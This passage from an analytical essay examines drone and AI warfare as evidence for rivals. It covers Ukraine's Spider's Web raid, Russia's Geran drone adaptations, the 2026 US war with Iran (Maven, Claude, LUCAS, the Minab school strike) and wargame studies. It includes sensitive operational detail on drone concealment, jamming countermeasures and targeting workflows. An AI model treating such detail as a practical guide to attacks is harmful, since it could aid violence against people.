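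Ukraine still keeps some information secret. Foreign companies can train models on its video without direct access to the sensitive data, and the ministry screens those companies for ties to Russia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. This resembles the mix of display and secrecy that Holmes recommended for navies.

### Operation Spider's Web

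On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones launched from trucks. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* gives the fullest account. Over more than 18 months, Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia and hid the drones in wooden cabins on ordinary cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who reportedly did not know what they were carrying, parked the trucks near the bases at set times.

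The SBU withdrew its people from Russia before the attack. Operators then opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones, which cost $600 to $1,000 each. The pilots controlled them through Russian mobile phone networks. Because the drones started so close to the runways, they got past air defences designed for larger threats from farther away. The trucks blew up afterwards, which kept Russia from examining the equipment. The drones attacked four bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth failed because the munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

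Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. CSIS at one point says more than 40 were destroyed, but the photographs support a much lower number. The estimates below come from Janes, Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) and Economics of Power's *Spider's Web, One Year Later*.

| Who counted | Aircraft hit or damaged, including destroyed | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 | No separate figure |
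| NATO officials | At least 40 | No separate figure |
| US officials | 20 | Around 10 |
| CyberBoroshno, a Ukrainian open-source group | 22 confirmed | No separate figure |
| Janes, from video and satellite images | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |

CyberBoroshno counted only confirmed damage, so its figure of 22 aircraft is a minimum. Janes reaches 22 only by including eight possible cases. The SBU did not release all its footage, so the true number may be higher. Seven of the 12 aircraft Janes lists as destroyed were Tu-95MS bombers. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, cites an uncertain estimate of 52 in service before the attack, which would make the loss about 13%. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95MS and builds only one strategic bomber of any kind a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). By any of these counts, drones worth little more than $100,000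 in total did damage that Russia will need years to repair.

AI apparently had a minor part in Operation Spider's Web. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". An ordinary autopilot can follow a preplanned route, and the drones carried a free one called ArduPilot. Recognising an aircraft at the end of the route is harder. Ukrainian planners reportedly trained image-recognition software on old Soviet bombers in a museum so that it could find weak points such as fuel tanks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* says such programs are often simple algorithms trained on very specific data. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone used one to strike autonomously. Militarnyi denies that the drones were a swarm and credits the result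 to planning, deception and logistics.

The SBU publicized the attack almost at once, issuing a statement and videos by 2 June and later releasing pictures of the planning and of the special containers (Trench Art's *Russia Had 120 Bombers, Then Drones Struck*). Describing the trucks revealed little to Russia, which had already seen them. The attack fell on a Russian air force holiday and the day before Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul, so Ukraine may have picked the date for effect. But Ukraine was preparing the operation long before the talks were scheduled, so the talks cannot have been the reason for it.

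Within 11 days of the raid, Russia had moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases, according to satellite images described in The Moscow Times' *Russia Relocates Strategic Bombers After Ukraine's 'Spider's Web' Drone Attack* (2025). Some went to Ukrainka, the base that the SBU had tried and failed to hit (The Kyiv Independent's *Russia reportedly redeploys bombers to Far East bases after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*). But Russia kept bombing Ukrainian cities. Trench Art's *Ukraine's Smuggled Drone Raid May Have Knocked Out an 8th Tu-95 Bomber* reports that surviving bombers resumed their missile attacks at a slower pace, and that Russia launched more one-way attack drones instead. Russia's drone production was already growing, so part of the shift to drones would probably have happened anyway.

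Some Russians did not believe that Ukraine was behind the Spider's Web operation. The German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web* found that prominent military bloggers credited British intelligence, and that some worried Russia might not withstand a direct confrontation with Britain. The bloggers' views are not necessarily those of the General Staff, but CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* judged that the Kremlin had also concluded that the United States had helped, and might respond with nuclear threats against the West. A state that credits an attack to the wrong country may raise its estimate of that country's capabilities rather than the attacker's.

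Governments outside the war drew lessons about their own airfields. The day after the attack, General David Allvin, the US Air Force's chief of staff, said Americans might wonder what they would do in Russia's place. Chinese forces later held drills in defending against similar attacks.

### Russia's displays and its adaptation

Russia advertises its drones as well. The Lancet, a one-way attack drone from the Russian company ZALA, became famous through videos of it diving into Ukrainian howitzers and air-defence vehicles. In July 2023, Russian state television showed ZALA building more of them in a converted shopping centre. Russian channels had little reason to post videos of misses. Ukrainian crews put up wire cages and decoys, but they would have done so even without the videos.

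Russia's largest drone programme began with an Iranian weapon, the Shahed-136. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* dates the first shipment to August 2022. About three months later, Russian officials agreed to pay $1.75 billion for the right to build it at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. A second factory followed in Izhevsk in 2023. Russia calls its version the Geran. By August 2026, it was making thousands of Geran-type drones a month, according to Militarnyi. By then, the United States had also built its own copy of the Shahed.

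The first Geran drones, used in 2022, sent nothing back to their crews. In November 2023 Ukrainians found one with a phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. The modem probably reported the drone's position over Ukrainian mobile networks, so that the crew could locate air defences from where the signal stopped. By June 2025 almost every Geran had such a device. By early 2026 Gerans were relaying radio signals to one another, which let operators in Russia watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. According to CSIS, engineers try modifications in combat, then mass-produce those that work and drop the rest, in a cycle measured in weeks.

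Both sides also reorganised their forces. Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. That August, Russia set up Rubikon, a centre that tests drones and tactics, trains other units and sends out its own crews to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles. In December 2024 Russia's defence minister announced plans for an unmanned branch like Ukraine's, and the branch existed a year later. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis, describes Russia systematically expanding it around a single digital network. SCSP's *Adaptation War*, a study of military learning for an American think tank, calls the Russians "fast followers" where they do not innovate themselves.

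Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, most of them small. A draft Russian strategy aims for 130,000 larger uncrewed aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. Planned defence spending rose from 10.8 trillion roubles for 2024 to 13.5 trillion for 2025, but this also paid for soldiers, shells and missiles, so the increase is a poor measure of Russia's response to Ukrainian drones.

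Russia would have had to do most of this even if Ukraine had never published a video. An army under attack learns from its own losses, has wreckage to study and can test a remedy the same week. A distant rival has to decide whether the war resembles one it might fight, and then persuade its finance ministry to fund a response. *Adaptation War* makes a similar distinction between Russia and Ukraine, which adapt in combat, and China and the United States, which adapt in peacetime. Russia's rapid changes are therefore not evidence that combat demonstrations make onlookers invest.

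Countries watching the war can also learn from those fighting it. *Adaptation War* argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now share what they learn. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition, partly because of such sharing. A Chinese engineer with access to Russian test reports would know much more than one who had seen only the videos.

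### How quickly an advantage decays

The contest over jamming shows how long a new weapon stays ahead of its countermeasures. By 2023 both armies were jamming the radio links of FPV drones along much of the front. In March 2024 Ukrainians recovered a Russian FPV drone that trailed a hair-thin optical fibre from a spool. The fibre carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. However, the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag or break. A year later Russian crews, including Rubikon's, used many of these drones to cut the supply road of Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine produced its own in large numbers during 2025.

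Jammers do not affect fibre-optic drones, so defenders have to stop them physically. Both sides hung nets over supply roads, and soldiers shot at drones or sent up interceptors, which are small, fast drones that ram other drones or explode beside them. Ukraine also used interceptors against Gerans, and by January 2026 it was producing about 1,500 interceptors a day. Russia mounted air-to-air missiles on some Gerans and introduced two new jet-powered models in 2026, one of which can reach about 500 km/h.

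| Date | New measure | What it was meant to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Jamming along much of the front | Radio-controlled FPV drones |
| March 2024 | First known Russian fibre-optic FPV drone | Jamming |
| 2025 | AI terminal guidance on many Ukrainian FPV drones | Jamming |
| 2025 | Nets and interceptor drones in large numbers | Fibre-optic FPV drones and Gerans |
| 2026 | Geran-4 and Geran-5 jet drones | Interceptors and other air defences |

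Buzzard, who had led the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine, reported in November 2026 that Ukraine was again working urgently on new interceptors because Russian drones had become faster and more sophisticated (*Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*).

The Geran's satellite navigation changed even faster. Its antenna has several elements, and software combines their signals to cancel interference from particular directions. Four elements can cope with three jammers, and eight with seven. Ukraine's monthly interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May, and an apparent Russian technical report attributed this to a flaw in an eight-element antenna. By January 2025 Gerans carried an eight-element antenna with a better layout. A 16-element version appeared by March and another design about three months later. Those intervals are close to the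 twelve weeks in the earlier example of a software countermeasure, which left the defender with about eight weeks of deterrence. Even so, a Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that jamming still neutralised nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks.

An army far from the war can easily buy equipment for a stage of the fighting that has already passed. If an army had studied the front in early 2024 and ordered jammers for delivery two years later, they would have arrived when both sides were flying fibre-optic drones, which no jammer can stop. The jammers would still be useful against drones with radio links, but the army would also need nets and interceptors it had not ordered.

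## What did the United States show in its 2026 war with Iran?

The American military had watched the war in Ukraine from afar, and in 2026 it fought Iran using a copy of the drone that Russia had been sending over Ukrainian cities. American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. By the official count, the American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

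### What officials disclosed and what they left out

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Central Command | First combat use of the LUCAS drone |
| Early March | The Washington Post, Bloomberg and others | Reported use of the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude |
| 11 March | Admiral Cooper | AI tools had cut work from hours or days to seconds, and humans made the final decisions |
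| 12 March | Central Command | A fact sheet with about 6,000 targets and 30 kinds of American equipment |
| 12 March | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | How Maven turns data into options for a strike |
| 8 April | The White House | More than 13,000 targets, with totals for several types |
| 22 September | Stanley and another Pentagon official | Maven's users had doubled since January, and secure computing power was short |

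Cooper named no software, but that can't have hidden Maven's existence from Iran. After earlier American strikes in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, had said that Project Maven helped identify the targets. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, describes this as the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes. Press reports had also linked Claude to the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Stanley gave his account of Maven the day after Cooper's video, at a conference held by Palantir, which makes Maven.

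None of these disclosures included Maven's error rate, how many of its proposals officers rejected, or which sensors had detected a particular target. Green and Long's reasoning implies that officials were right to keep such details secret.

U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists bombers, fighters, drones, ships and refuelling tankers, and ends with "special capabilities we can't list here!" Maven is not on the list. The closing line fits Mahnken's idea that a state can benefit from a reputation for having more in reserve. But it is weak evidence of such a reserve, since a government with no secret weapons could easily print the same line.

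### How Maven gets from data to a strike order

A planned American air strike normally goes through six steps, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) takes from Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

1. A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools.
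3. A weapons specialist matches the targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff use the plan to write air tasking orders, which assign strikes to units.

Maven shortens several of these steps by putting them into one program. According to Stanley's account, reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the software first collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield. An officer picks a target in that picture. Maven then identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit it and proposes a direction of attack and a munition, which the officer can accept with a click. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. After the strike,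 the combined system can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also describes Maven as condensing hours or days of work into minutes. Cooper's "seconds" therefore probably refers to single tasks, such as searching data, rather than the whole process from detection to order.

Reports disagree about what Claude contributed. Claude is a large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, and Klare dates its merger with Maven to late 2024. According to a Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026), Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that helps the other modules work together and does not itself recommend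 targets. It also points out that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate large language models. Both accounts could be accurate, because an officer who types a request for all Iranian radar stations in order of importance may well feel that Claude chose the targets, even if Claude only passed the request to other models and presented their answer.

Meanwhile, the government was trying to remove this component. Shortly before Cooper's video, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company had sued. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, refused to let a contractor decide how the military uses its tools. By September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised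 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Because the dispute was public, foreign intelligence services could read in newspapers about a supplier to the American targeting system and its coming replacement. If Defense One is right about Claude's limited role, though, the change would have done little to slow Maven.

### LUCAS, the American Shahed

Central Command was much more open about LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. It is modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that costs $20,000 to $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres, according to *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026). The Washington Examiner quotes an American summary of how the drone was copied: "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America".

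The Arizona company SpektreWorks originally developed LUCAS to imitate the Shahed in training. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* describes how it became a weapon. The company showed the drone in the Pentagon courtyard in July 2025, and a month later the Air Force began looking for an "exact replica" of the Shahed. In December, Central Command announced that it had sent a "squadron" of LUCAS drones to the Middle East, and the Navy test-launched one from a warship in the Persian Gulf. Horowitz and Kahn write that the drone went through the Pentagon's purchasing system in just 18 months.

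On 28 February a unit called Task Force Scorpion Strike used LUCAS drones against Iran. Central Command publicly credited Iran with the design and said the drones were "now delivering American-made retribution". On 17 March Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to build them in large numbers.

LUCAS was a safe weapon to show because it was a copy of Iran's own drone and could teach Iranian engineers little. But the United States did not reveal how many it had. A Central Command official told Defense One that the December "squadron" "could be 100 or 2,000", and would not say how many drones had flown in the first strikes. A precise figure would have helped Iran decide how many interceptors to keep for them. But the United States would have had good reason to give the same answer if it had only 100, so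 Iran could not tell whether it faced a new weapon in large numbers or a well-publicised trial. In the second week of the war, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that it was unclear how many the United States could produce.

The LUCAS drone is poor evidence about AI because it may not need any. It is better evidence about investment, since the United States built it in response to a rival's weapon. The causal link is unusually firm because engineers took apart and copied an existing Iranian drone, the Shahed. It is harder to call the Shahed a successful Iranian signal. Horowitz and Kahn think LUCAS shows that the Pentagon had absorbed lessons from Ukraine, where Russia was flying Shaheds. Iran sold Russia the drone and the right to make it, and there is no sign that it did so to impress Washington.

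The plan to mass-produce LUCAS came 17 days after the drone's combat debut, so the war may have hastened it. But the Pentagon was already expanding its efforts to buy cheap attack drones, and it was using up expensive missiles that take years to replace. Although the Shahed's record explains the design of LUCAS, we can't tell from it how much of the later growth in the Pentagon's drone budget Iran caused.

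### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Many early reports gave totals of about 170. In April the local prosecutor lowered Iran's count from 168 to 156.

The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once been part of the base. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Investigators preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that Central Command officers had set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report republished in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in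 Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The Times published the report on 11 March, the day of Cooper's video, so the claim that AI had made American targeting faster appeared alongside evidence that nobody had checked a target properly.

Later reports described more missed warnings. Semafor reported that public information and satellite images had shown a school with new walls and its own entrance. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school and that the target databases had flaws. In July, three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

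Reporting available by July had not made clear what part AI played in the strike. In March, Central Command declined to discuss it, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Klare, however, writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list that humans had not adequately supervised. He too calls AI's role unclear and thinks the old maps were the most likely cause.

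In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues against treating Minab as an AI accident. She compares it with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021, which killed 10 misidentified civilians. Both happened before Claude was part of Maven, so bad intelligence and poor checks can kill civilians without it.

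Defense One argues that Maven nonetheless contributed, by letting staff produce targets faster than they could verify them. This is plausible. If an analyst needs an hour to compare old and new satellite images of one site, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts a full eight-hour day. If software speeds up proposing and planning strikes but not this check, the check becomes the slowest step and the one a hurried staff is most tempted to skip. If they skipped it, AI would be a contributing cause even if humans made every error in the data. The Pentagon had not disclosed who reviewed the Minab target or when, so it is unclear whether this happened there.

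American officials regularly published the number of targets they had hit, but they were slow to explain the school strike. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official said the subsequent delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years (Egypt Independent, republishing CNN). As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. In July, members of Congress were still asking for the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

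### Iran fought on

Iran responded to the first strikes by demonstrating its own weapons. Its Shahed drones attacked the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, and a few got through. By 2 March the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 174 ballistic missiles, eight cruise missiles and 689 drones aimed at it. Horowitz and Kahn compare the price of a Patriot interceptor, about $4 million, with that of the drone it may have to shoot down, about $35,000. For the price of one interceptor, Iran could build more than 110 drones. A defender could also run out of interceptors before it ran out of money, since the manufacturer made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025.

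Drones also appear to have destroyed a $500 million American missile-defence radar in Jordan. The Washington Examiner reports that MizarVision, a Shanghai company, had been publishing satellite images with AI-generated labels on American aircraft and air defences, and that Iran later attacked several of the places shown. Iran may have used other sources to choose those targets, but the images were free, and Iran could have used them without its own equivalent of Maven.

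By 10 March Iran was launching 90% fewer ballistic missiles and 83% fewer drones than at the start of the war, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (DefenseScoop). This is the best evidence that the American campaign was working, but it didn't mean that Iran was running out of missiles. In November US officials estimated, with low confidence, that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, and a Western official said it was making up to 50 a month (Croucher 2026, *How Iran can still build missiles*). Even at 50 a month, Iran would have made only about 350 since the April ceasefire, so unless it had imported complete missiles, more than 1,100 must have survived the spring bombing. In March, Iran must have been saving many of its missiles or unable to launch them.

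The bombing did not make Iran concede the main points in dispute. Iran agreed to the April ceasefire, but talks in Islamabad failed, and the United States imposed a naval blockade. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final settlement. Within days, President Donald Trump insisted that Iran had accepted nuclear inspections, while Iran said it had no plans to allow them at damaged sites (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)). Iran also wanted other countries to recognise its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes, and planned to charge ships a toll. Talks on 1 July ended with no sign of progress towards a lasting peace, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

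Fighting resumed a week later, and Trump declared the ceasefire over, though talks continued (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). In September Iran fired a barrage of missiles at a military base in Jordan (The National, *Iran has resumed ballistic missile production, report says*, 2026). According to Ynet's *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026), the United States carried out limited strikes on Iranian air defences in early November, while Tehran was considering Qatari proposals and demanding sanctions relief and an end to the blockade.

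The war was still unresolved in late November. The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) reported that the Senate had voted 51 to 48 against a resolution on the president's war powers, and that Trump had said only that "we'll see what happens after January 1". Iranian leaders could see that almost half the Senate had backed the resolution, and this may have influenced their view of American resolve more than anything they learned about how fast American staff could pick targets.

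Both governments made claims about Iran's arms industry that are hard to believe. In April Hegseth said that American strikes had "finished completely destroying" it. In October an Iranian defence ministry spokesman said that weapons production capacity had reached two and a half times its prewar level (*Weapons production capacity reaches 2.5 times pre-war level*, from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, 2026). The Western estimate of 50 missiles a month is about half the prewar rate. Hegseth wanted to show that the campaign had succeeded and Tehran that it had failed, so neither side would have learned much from the other's statement.

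Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, calls Iran's claims likely "bluster for deterrence purposes". He estimates that Israeli and American attacks since 2024 had targeted more than 40 sites in Iran's ballistic-missile industry, almost 20 in its cruise-missile industry and more than 20 in its drone industry. Iran could still assemble hundreds or perhaps thousands of weapons from parts made before the war. It would have to rebuild its factories and supply chains to keep producing weapons once those parts run out, or to design better ones.

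Iran was also still buying supplies abroad. Croucher's review of sanctions and court cases since 2005 covers propellant ingredients, carbon fibre, motors and machine tools that reached Iran through front companies in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions over Turkish cotton fibre used to make propellant. Iran would have needed most of these goods even without the war, and the need to replace bombed stocks is a simpler explanation for the rest than a reaction to AI.

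On 10 November, the IRGC released a video of what it called a new underground "missile city", which may have been a response to fast targeting specifically. But Croucher is unsure whether the site is new, and deep tunnels also protect missiles from slower targeting. The clearest thing Iran did was keep building and firing the missiles and drones it had relied on before.

### Congress, voters and Beijing

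Iran was already under attack, so some of the publicity was probably meant for other audiences. American voters are the most likely audience for several of the statements. Early in the war, Cooper said "Many of you may remember" the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, and that the first 24 hours of this war had been nearly double its scale. Iranian commanders did not need that comparison, and the boast about "American-made" drones also seems better suited to Americans than to an enemy.

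There is stronger evidence that officials had Congress in mind, because they asked it for money. On 9 March, two days before Cooper's video, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In September Stanley told a trade conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and called the result "magic on the battlefield". At the same event James Mazol, a senior research official, said the number of Maven users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. He then asked for funding for "AI Arsenal", a plan for government-owned data centres that was then before Congress (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

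The main reason to think the publicity was aimed at Beijing is that the United States had a motive. It wants to deter China from attacking Taiwan, and a war against a weaker country was a chance to show new weapons in combat. The Washington Examiner called the war a "demonstration platform", but that was a journalist's description, not a stated aim. Central Command's fact sheet doesn't mention China, and in the remarks quoted from his 11 March video, Cooper spoke of Iran and "the enemy". Officials may still have expected Chinese officers to pay attention, and Chinese analysts did study the war.

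If the campaign was meant to impress China, it also risked depleting weapons the United States would need to deter or fight China. The defence analyst Becca Wasser warned on the first day that American stocks of Tomahawk cruise missiles were limited and that they "would be vital in a China fight". Horowitz and Kahn worried that a long war would draw on interceptors stored in the Indo-Pacific to deter China. The appeal to Congress also exposed weaknesses. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Stanley questioned whether American supply chains could support strikes at that pace for months or years.

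## Can a rival tell what AI contributed?

A foreign analyst can photograph a stealth bomber and, if one crashes, study the pieces. When targeting software runs on a distant server, the analyst can see only the number of strikes, the craters and what people say about them. Hundreds of strikes in a day might be due to good software, but they might just as easily be due to more aircraft, better informants, a target list that staff spent years preparing, or rules that let officers approve targets on less evidence. Even GAO, which had American strike records from 1991, often couldn't tell which type of aircraft had destroyed a target.

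### Equal strike rates, different causes

Suppose Force A has 50 analysts and software that sifts the data, so each target takes one hour of human work. In an eight-hour day they approve 50 × 8 = 400 targets. Force B has no such software and needs 20 hours of human work per target, but its 1,000 analysts also approve 1,000 × 8 ÷ 20 = 400. If both have enough aircraft and bombs, they can strike the same number of targets each day. Force C also reaches 400, with 50 analysts and no software, because it skips most of the checks.

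| | Force A: software | Force B: more analysts | Force C: fewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Work per target | 1 hour | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Targets struck per day | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Shortest time from detection to strike order | 1 hour | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Wrong targets per day | 20 (5%) | 20 (5%) | 100 (25%) |

The times assume that each step has to wait for the one before it. Force B keeps up its daily total by working on many targets at once, but it can't process any one of them faster. If a missile launcher appears, fires and drives off after three hours, only A has a chance of hitting it. An enemy under attack can therefore learn a good deal about the attacker's speed by recording how long its launchers survive, but an onlooker would need those records. The first day of a war is a poor time to measure speed because staff may have had years to prepare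 the target list. The 1,000 targets that American forces struck in their first 24 hours over Iran are therefore weaker evidence about Maven than the survival times of launchers that moved later.

Staff numbers would let a rival tell A from B, but the rival would usually need a spy or a leak to get them. Neither staff numbers nor speed would let it tell A from C. For that it needs error rates, which can't be calculated until somebody establishes who or what was in each building. The attacker has a motive to count the dead as fighters, and the other side has a motive to count them as civilians. A real force can also be A and C at once, as Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender suggest.

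### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

Armed forces exaggerate what their software does when they want a bigger budget or a more cautious enemy. Vendors do it to make sales, and journalists do it because they want a new kind of war to write about. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* calls the present moment "daunting, if not disorienting" for anyone trying to separate the threats from the hype.

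Announced plans can mislead a rival too. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses the example of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's call for a rapid AI transformation and carrying it out. A rival who saw only the call would credit American forces with equipment they did not yet have.

The same organisations understate the software's role when lawyers or investigators are listening, or when they want to keep its abilities secret. A rival can therefore learn more about the IDF's audience than about Gospel itself from the IDF's changing descriptions of the program.

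Admissions that hurt the speaker, such as the cautious remarks about swarms by Swarmer's chief executive, deserve more weight. The Pentagon official's complaint about scarce computing power is weaker evidence because he was also asking for money to buy more.

### Signals that cost something

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies could make statements about AI more believable. It adds two mechanisms to Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs, and the four differ in when the sender incurs the costs.

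| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in test facilities |
| Installment costs | Continuously, in the future | Verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some chance of recovering the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

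Most of these examples are evidence of intentions, such as whether a state means to develop AI carefully. Beijing couldn't use any of them to work out how many of the strikes on Iran depended on Maven. Test facilities come closest, because a state that has paid for years of testing probably has more reliable weapons, but outsiders still don't see the results. CSET advises officials to consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability. It also warns that foreign officials may misread a signal if they don't know enough about the technology.

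In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) argues for testing autonomous weapons in the open. Sacks imagines a naval blockade by weapons programmed to fire at anything that comes within a set distance. Deterrence is most stable if the weapons are reliable and the approaching fleet knows it. If they are unreliable but the fleet believes they are reliable, the defender has a "tripwire bluff", which works until the fleet finds out. If they are reliable but nobody has seen them tested, the fleet can't be sure they work.

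*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) gives NATO nearly the opposite advice. It recommends "deterrence by ambiguity", meaning that the alliance should appear resilient while hiding its sensitive AI systems from adversaries. The two recommendations partly concern different information. An attacker needs to know where the blockade's red line is to avoid crossing it by accident, but it doesn't need to know how the weapons recognise a ship. Targeting software has no red line to announce, so open testing is less useful for it.

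### What players did when they could not tell

The experiment closest to the rival's problem is a wargame in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. In early 2023, 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups. One group's briefing described the opponent's AI capabilities, while the other's left them unknown. Everything else was the same, including the opponent's moves, which the organisers had scripted to worsen the crisis over three rounds.

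In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. Overall strategy and average escalation did not differ significantly between players who knew about the rival's AI and players who didn't. But the uninformed players picked more mid-level responses to probe the rival. Level 3 responses made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% in the informed group. They also picked the mildest responses less often, four times compared with the informed group's ten. In the third round, after the rival had launched large conventional strikes, the uninformed group hit back significantly harder. Both groups judged the risk of nuclear escalation to be about the same.

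This suggests that hiding AI capabilities can invite probing and a harder response once fighting starts. The evidence is tentative because there were few players, and CSIS wants more observations and more non-American participants. CSIS also describes the known capabilities as balanced, so the informed group may have been calmer because it knew the rival was not ahead.

Kunertova's report concludes that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, and that the AI label matters little by itself. Experts at a workshop considered how NATO should respond to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare.

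### Machines and resolve

Drones may be good evidence of capability but poor evidence of resolve, because the other side can shoot one down without killing anyone.

In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested how much the reaction to losing an aircraft depends on whether it had a crew. In autumn 2017, 28 people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing a US air operations planning cell. All the teams learned that a hostile state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams were told it was a Predator drone, and three were told it was a plane whose crew of four had died. None of the drone teams used force, and one player called the drone "a mostly disposable asset". All three teams that lost a crew planned airstrikes, and most also sent troops across the border to recover the bodies.

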